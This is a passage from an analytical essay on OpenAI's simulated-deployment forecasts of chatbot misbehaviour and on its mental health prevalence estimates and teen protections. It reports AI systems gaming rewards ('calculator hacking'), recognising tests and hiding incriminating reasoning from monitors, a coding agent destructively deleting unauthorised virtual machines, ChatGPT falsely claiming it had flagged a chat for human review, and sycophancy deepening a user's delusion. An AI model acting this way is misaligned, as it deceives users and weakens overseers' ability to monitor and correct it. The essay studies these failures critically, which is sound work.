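| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

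The simulation very accurately forecast the rise in lying about tools, which became three times as common. A company that assumed no change would have missed this increase. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would halve and that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and both increased. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Without the error on fabricated facts, its average score would have been better than the score from assuming no change.

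Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. But this split groups behaviours by how much they turned out to change. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that changed most, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

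The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied that eight rates would change by a factor of 1.5 or more from those measured for GPT-5.2. Five of the eight moved in the predicted direction. A predicted change is therefore a useful reason to investigate, but I wouldn't block a launch on it alone.

The result against difficult prompts is also fragile. The simulation's rates were closer for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, and they do not treat the test as confirmatory. The original March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before the release, did not clearly beat either an assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or difficult prompts (p = 0.13). Williams and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these results, including a correction that made their method look worse.

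### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product properly. The researchers separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

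The first factor compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it isolates the change in how people use the chatbot. The second compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in the real product, which isolates the faults of the simulation. The two factors can partly cancel out if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, a problem they say they have since fixed.

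This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict people's behavior. It also suggests an easy check before any release, which is to replay the current model's conversations and see whether the replay reproduces the known failure rates. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the forecasts for the next model.

The choice of conversations also matters. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would probably have worked better.

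### Calculator hacking and the search for unknown faults

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. For example, a user might ask for 18% of 2,350 and get the right answer but wrongly believe it came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training in a way its designers did not intend.

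When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release by replaying conversations with GPT-5, their auditor found the behaviour, although GPT-5 had not shown this fault in the original conversations. A test suite would have covered it only if someone had already imagined a chatbot doing arithmetic in a browser.

But this is one success, achieved in retrospect, with a fault that was quite common. The team knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the whole period, so we can't calculate how often the auditor misses one.

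OpenAI gives two limits on what it can detect. The first is that the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In 200,000 replies, a behaviour at exactly that rate would occur once on average, with a 37% chance of not occurring at all.

The second limit is about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000, and concerns new kinds of fault in the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations after release. This limit is less sensitive even though the sample was larger. The researchers assumed that the auditor would notice any fault that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for as many as ten unknown faults. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, each fault could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In 700,000 conversations, this requires an expected 20 occurrences:

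$$\frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 0.0029\%.$$

The audit found no new fault. We can conclude that none was more common than 0.0029% only if the auditor notices every fault that occurs ten times, which the team assumed but did not measure. At one billion messages a day, a fault just below this limit would still occur more than 28,000 times daily.

### Could the model tell that it was a test?

Replayed conversations should also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because real people wrote them for their own reasons.

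The researchers gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. The copies classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional evaluations, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and tests for deception, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of the real conversations that the copies misclassified came from people who were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework.

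The team also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which means thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of the tests for deception and 76% of those for reward hacking. The model explicitly stated that it was undergoing an alignment test less often, in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

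The model was slightly less suspicious in the simulation than in real use. One plausible explanation, from a comment below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. A simulation without working tools has fewer such surprises.

These results are strong evidence that conventional tests are easy to recognise, but weaker evidence that simulated conversations can't be distinguished from real ones. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, so a more careful detector might still tell them apart despite the similar percentages. A better test would show the detector a real reply and a simulated reply to the same message and ask which is real, as OpenAI did for its coding agent.

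### Imitating files, websites and other tools

A replay is simple when the chatbot only has to write text. A coding agent may open hundreds of files, run programs and send requests to other computers before it replies, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Engineers could connect the unreleased model to the live systems instead, but then it might delete or leak real data during the test.

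OpenAI solves this by using a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file or run a command, the second model writes what the computer would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using GPT-5.4's tasks to simulate GPT-5.5.

At first, a judge model shown the real and simulated versions of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

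The original record helps most when the new model does the same things as the old one, because the simulator can then repeat the original response. When the new model does something different, the simulator has to invent more. So the simulation is probably least reliable in the cases testers most want to see, where the new model behaves in a way the old one never did.

Two later releases suggest that the near-perfect score depended partly on the models involved. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated versions won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so the imitation was still good but no longer indistinguishable.

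OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation 9.6% of the time in simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models produced the original conversations, so the 0.76% figure is not directly comparable. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. Even so, GPT-5.2's low rates of evaluation awareness evidently do not hold for every later model.

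### WildChat and what outsiders can test

Outside researchers without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

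*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the trial to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although people had written those conversations two years before the model existed.

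For six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is not surprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. The error rose more for some behaviours, and Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

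A public collection of conversations also allows comparisons between models from different companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them nearly identically (correlation 0.97).

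Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this agreement means that ordinary conversations give a good indication of how a model behaves when much is at stake, or that Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Their use of a different OpenAI judge can't rule this out.

An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to detect that one chatbot shows a common fault several times as often as another, but not to verify a company's claim that the rate of a fault has fallen by a third.

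### What one replayed reply leaves out

The grader is the weakest part of the check after release. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will flag about 18 replies per 100,000, and more than half of them will be harmless. If a new model halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only from 18 to 14 per 100,000.

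The same grader labels the simulated and real replies, so its errors affect both the forecast and the measured rate. If the true rate is 10 but the grader's errors raise both figures to 18, the forecast looks perfect. Agreement between the two figures shows that the simulation resembles the product, but not that either figure is right. OpenAI reused graders it had already validated for its system cards, and it acknowledges that the one for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

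Graders that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being honest and legible, which may be becoming less safe to assume. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. If a later model conceals its intentions more often, the measured rate of deception could fall while the true rate rises.

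Replaying a single reply is another simplification. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so testers see how the new model continues the conversation but not how it would have shaped it from the start. GPT-4o's flattery was partly this kind of problem, since a chatbot that agrees a little too readily can lead a user further with each reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments. But the forecast for emotional reliance, which develops over long relationships with a chatbot, was too low by a factor of three. I suspect longer simulations would help with that behaviour, although a simulated user may not become attached the way a real one does.

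Failures in new uses are even harder to predict. If a company gives its chatbot access to people's bank accounts, no old conversation will contain a request to move money. The good results for the GPT-5 series come from launches where the product changed fairly gradually, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold after a sudden change.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

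A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. At one billion messages a day, an event that occurs once in ten million messages still happens 100 times a day.

If testers know which kinds of conversations are dangerous, they can sample more of them. Suppose 1% of conversations concern computer security, and the model fails catastrophically in one of every 100,000 of these and nowhere else. The overall rate is then one in ten million. A million conversations drawn only from that 1% would contain about ten failures, and the testers could multiply the measured rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called stratified sampling, for future versions. It doesn't help with failures in conversations that nobody thought were dangerous.

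*Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Williams and colleagues cite, describes a method meant to predict failures that did not occur in the test. A normal test records only whether a prompt produced a bad reply. This method instead estimates how often each prompt would produce one if testers repeated it many times. Most of these rates are tiny, but a few are much larger, and the largest tends to grow predictably as testers add prompts.

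The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. If $p_n$ is the largest probability we expect among $n$ prompts, the forecast takes the form

$$-\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where testers estimate $C$ and $k$ from the riskiest prompts in their sample. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in $10^{12}$ chance of producing a certain dangerous reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in $10^{9}$ chance. The exponent has fallen from 12 to 9, or by a quarter, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time, it will be about 3.8 at a million prompts, which is a probability of roughly one in 6,000. A million users would then include somebody with a realistic chance of getting the reply, although the test never produced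 it once.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict failures at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested, for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Forecasting would complement deployment simulation well, because the replayed conversations would supply realistic prompts and the extrapolation would estimate failures across more prompts than were replayed.

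Testers can calculate the probability of one exact reply from the model's token probabilities, but dangerous advice can take many forms, and estimating the chance of any of them may require generating thousands of replies to each prompt. Extreme-value forecasting also assumes that the riskiest prompts in use follow the same pattern as the riskiest ones in the sample. That assumption could fail if a new feature creates a new kind of risk. Williams and colleagues did not test the method's accuracy on their own data from ChatGPT conversations.

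### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI began publishing such estimates before the June paper. In its system card for GPT-5.4, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The revised simulation in April forecast 36.5, and the real rate in the study was 63.4. The revised simulation was supposed to be better, but its forecast was less accurate for this behaviour. One case is little evidence about the change as a whole.

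OpenAI published similar estimates for GPT-5.5 but never compared them fairly with the real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the simulation had changed too much in the meantime for the two to be comparable. The company promised to prioritize such checks in future. It could avoid the problem by keeping each old set of graders and running it once more on the new model's conversations, alongside the improved set.

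The July card has forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so any bias that affects both should largely cancel out. OpenAI predicted about the same amount of prohibited content overall, but 40% more prohibited sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. It also predicted that the model would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often, and found no calculator hacking.

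OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk. The rate is low, but over a billion messages a day, the increase would mean 200,000 more violations. The rise may also be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

In the clearest success since June, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent for its own staff and predicted that it would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5. Serious misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them.

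In September, OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra also recognised tests more often, which might have improved its behaviour. OpenAI therefore compared only tasks where neither model had shown signs of suspecting a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, although it can't rule out suspicions that Astra did not write down.

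The safety and alignment chapters of the Astra card contain no forecasts for ChatGPT conversations and no check of the July forecasts. The model safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, have no section on such forecasts either. They report results on difficult prompts, but OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts do not represent average use.

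## Counting mental health emergencies in ChatGPT conversations

Deployment simulation counts a model's bad replies, but the harm they do depends partly on who receives them. A reply that encourages a strange idea may amuse one user and endanger another who is becoming psychotic. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. Such emergencies are so rare that a tiny error in the software that detects them can change the estimate severalfold.

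### What OpenAI was not looking for

OpenAI had tested its models' answers to questions about suicide and self-harm for years, but it did not search users' conversations for signs of distress until 2025. Before then, it could know that a model answered test prompts well but not how many users were in danger.

Some employees had seen the risk much earlier. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an app called Replika used OpenAI's language model for its chatbot companions, and some users wrote that they depended on these companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

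OpenAI first studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT in late 2024, with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed surveys from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

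### Taxonomies, graders and clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process the company then built. Staff define a kind of harm, measure it, check the definition with outside experts, retrain the model or change the product, and measure again.

OpenAI sets out the definitions in detailed guides it calls taxonomies. Each one describes one kind of sensitive conversation and what the model should and should not do in it. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, separates ordinary enjoyment of the chatbot from an exclusive attachment that damages a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Graders use these guides to judge conversations.

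More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote model answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI used this work in an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that neither test was available when the company launched the 15 August version, which later scored only 27% on the test for delusions, psychosis and mania.

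### The October 2025 estimates

The post reports three kinds of result that are easy to confuse: prevalence among users, the model's scores on hard tests, and clinicians' ratings of the model.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence among weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Prevalence among messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliance on hard tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
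| Clinicians' ratings, fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. So about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. We can't add the categories together, because one person may appear in several.

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

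None of these numbers measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have got good advice. People can also be in danger without writing anything that reveals it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Being prone to delusional thinking is much more common than showing signs of psychosis in a given week, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

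### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of an emergency, which is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, and a classifier checks every message. Its recall is 99%, so it flags 99 of every 100 real cases. Its specificity, the share of harmless messages it doesn't flag, is 99.9%.

A million messages then contain 100 real cases, of which the classifier flags 99. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages, or about 1,000. The precision is therefore

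$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%.$$

Ten out of eleven flags are false alarms, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly. Doctors face the same base-rate problem when they screen healthy people for rare diseases. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, explaining that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

The problem makes human review very expensive. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at that volume this hypothetical classifier would produce nearly 2.9 million flags daily. If one person could check 200 flags a day, OpenAI would need more than 14,000 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up.

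### Correcting the count

A company that only wants to know the prevalence does not need to identify each person correctly. It can subtract the false alarms it expects. If $p$ is the true prevalence, the share of messages that the classifier flags is

$$\text{flag rate} = p \times \text{recall} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

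In the example, the flag rate is about 0.11%, and the formula returns the true prevalence of 0.01%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity, which engineers have to estimate. The next table keeps the flag rate and recall fixed and changes only the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | about zero |
| 99.90% | 0.010% |
| 99.95% | 0.061% |
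| 99.99% | 0.101% |

If the engineers assume 99.95% instead of 99.90%, the estimate rises about sixfold. With 800 million users, an error of that size could produce an estimate of three million people when the true number is half a million.

Measuring specificity directly is hopeless at this level. To get the prevalence within 20% of its true value, people would have to label about ten million harmless messages. It is much cheaper to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged messages. If 90 out of 1,000 are real cases, the precision is about 9%, give or take two points, and

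$$p = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

This needs 1,000 labels instead of ten million, but it leaves the recall uncertain. In the example, the classifier misses one case per million messages, so a reviewer could read unflagged messages for years without finding one. Engineers can check messages that the classifier almost flagged, or test it on conversations written by clinicians, but neither method will reveal a kind of distress that nobody has thought of. If the recall were 50% instead of 99%, the true prevalence would be nearly twice the estimate.

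Counting users instead of messages adds another difficulty, because each message is another chance for a false alarm. With a specificity of 99.9% and independent errors, about 2.5% of healthy people who send 25 messages a week would be falsely flagged at least once. That is 35 times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, so its method must either be much more specific than the classifier in the example or correct for false alarms. OpenAI published neither the recall nor the specificity, and it warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improve. Outsiders can treat its figure as a rough indication, but they can't calculate a margin of error.

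### What the hard tests and clinicians measured

The October model complied with OpenAI's taxonomy in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The prompts were again deliberately difficult, so the 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people each week got a bad answer.

OpenAI estimates that the share of inadequate answers in real traffic fell by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for psychosis and mania, and about 80% for emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the rates before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad answer.

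The hard tests probably exaggerate the improvement as well. On the test for delusions, psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Because a model's answers vary, some of those failures happened by chance, and even an unchanged model would do somewhat better on a second attempt. This can't explain most of the drop in failures, but it is a reason to prefer the 65% figure.

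For the third kind of result, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model involved in the sycophancy incident. These ratings don't rely on OpenAI's graders, but the percentages can't be compared with the other results, which use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline instead of the older GPT-4o.

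The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, which OpenAI calls fair. Some agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often the clinicians approved of a response, which OpenAI does not report. Two clinicians approving responses at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%. Agreement of 71% would be well above chance in the first case but barely above it in the second.

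A grader cannot be much more reliable than the experts who define its task. Even when a model complies with the taxonomy 91% of the time, a psychiatrist might still object to many of the compliant answers. The agreement figure also covers only whether ChatGPT responded well. The prevalence estimates depend on whether the user was showing signs of an emergency, and OpenAI published no agreement figure for that judgement.

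### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. ChatGPT had periodically suggested that he call a crisis hotline but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Several causes probably contribute. A language model continues the text it receives, so another agreeable reply becomes more likely after hundreds of warm, agreeable ones. A very long conversation may also exceed what the harness can pass to the model, in which case the harness may drop an early warning sign. Training and test conversations are usually much shorter than the ones in which people get into trouble.

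Long conversations also give the model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a conversation with 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one dangerous reply. The risk per reply may also rise as the conversation goes on, which would make the overall chance higher.

Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that even the newer model could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI reported in October that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations, but did not say whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. The difference is large, because a model that handles each risky message correctly 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of handling 50 of them correctly.

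### Safety summaries across chats

Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks for help with a letter to their sister. The request looks harmless without the context of Monday's conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes written by a model trained for safety reasoning. The model writes a note when a conversation contains signs of serious danger involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. If the note is relevant to a later conversation, ChatGPT receives it and can respond more carefully, for instance by withholding details or suggesting help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalise ordinary chats.

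OpenAI tested the notes and the accompanying training on conversations designed to be difficult.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The percentages refer to how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, but a rate that rises by half cannot have started above 67%, or it would end above 100%. So before the change, the model failed in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The May tests were evidently much harder than the October ones, on which OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability, so the October figure was a poor predictor of how the model would handle slowly developing risks.

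In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note could affect a user's later chats. If a novelist asks for help with a suicidal character and the note records the feelings as the novelist's own, ChatGPT may become unusually cautious without the user knowing why. An average of 4.34 could come from many slightly imprecise notes or a few badly wrong ones. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes, but few everyday chats would involve such an error.

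### Allan Brooks's million-word conversation

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied a single case in detail. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over about three weeks in 2025, in an exchange of more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

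*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Adler's finding that, when Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. It could not do this. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added such a feature, and it confirmed that it had not.

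Brooks contacted OpenAI himself and described the psychological harm in detail. Support staff mostly sent generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the safety team.

Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect when ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but that its safety process did not use their output. If he is right, better recall would not have helped Brooks, because nobody would have acted on the flag.

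OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. That is a fair point about the model, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the support team, which had a clear report from a customer and didn't need a classifier to find him.

### Adler's call for regular figures

Adler wanted OpenAI to publish data on how common such spirals are, which one conversation cannot show. In a New York Times essay reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly. He considered the October estimates a small step, but objected that they included no earlier figures for comparison.

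He had also warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes this warning and notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's post announced a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short. A fixed timetable would help, because a company that has to publish every quarter can't wait until it has good results.

OpenAI would presumably say in its defence that its methods are still changing, and it did caution that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. Statistical agencies handle changes in method by measuring one period with both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of the change in the figures comes from the method. OpenAI could do the same at modest cost.

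OpenAI's May 2026 post contains no new prevalence estimates, and the company does not appear to have updated the percentages since October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), from September, offers researchers an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covering everyday problems as well as emergencies. The test can help outsiders compare models but not count users in distress. There is no particular reason to think the old percentages still hold, but if they did, 1.2 billion weekly users would include 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning.

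In a later comparison, the deployment study by Williams and colleagues found that the rate of bad replies involving emotional reliance more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The study measured bad replies rather than users in distress, and it did not cover the default model that OpenAI updated in October 2025, so we can't say that the earlier improvement disappeared. But an increase that large between two releases is a good reason to publish the rate regularly.

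### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch with more than 4,000 prompts. The report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

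The mental health test had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. With these labels, one can calculate something like recall, the share of those 201 prompts for which the chatbot offered a crisis resource.

| Share of the 201 prompts where ChatGPT... | Before launch | After launch |
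|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance. Referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. Because it both missed real emergencies and raised false alarms, making it more cautious would not fix both problems.

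The Institute found that ChatGPT generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound. But it had nearly stopped asking questions such as whether the teenager was safe right now. In one conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred, evidently because OpenAI's A/B testing had continued during an apparent emergency.

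The before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the teen settings, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same months. The Institute acknowledges this limitation and also acknowledges that it did not measure how well its raters agreed.

OpenAI disputes the results on referrals. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company replied that larger-scale data shows ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to users under 18 over the period. That total could rise even if ChatGPT missed a larger share of emergencies, because more teenagers might have discussed a crisis or ChatGPT might have offered hotlines unnecessarily more often. To rebut the Institute, OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT made a referral when one was warranted.

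The two sides also disagree about age prediction, which is supposed to move teenagers with adult accounts into the teen version. Testers spent seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, telling ChatGPT they were 13, and none of the accounts switched. The test shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version after stating their age, but it was too short to show that the system fails, because OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks.

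### Why no alert reached the parents

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert if OpenAI detects a high-risk conversation. The Institute tested this with more than a dozen new linked accounts. No parent account received an alert when testers posing as teenagers spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour.

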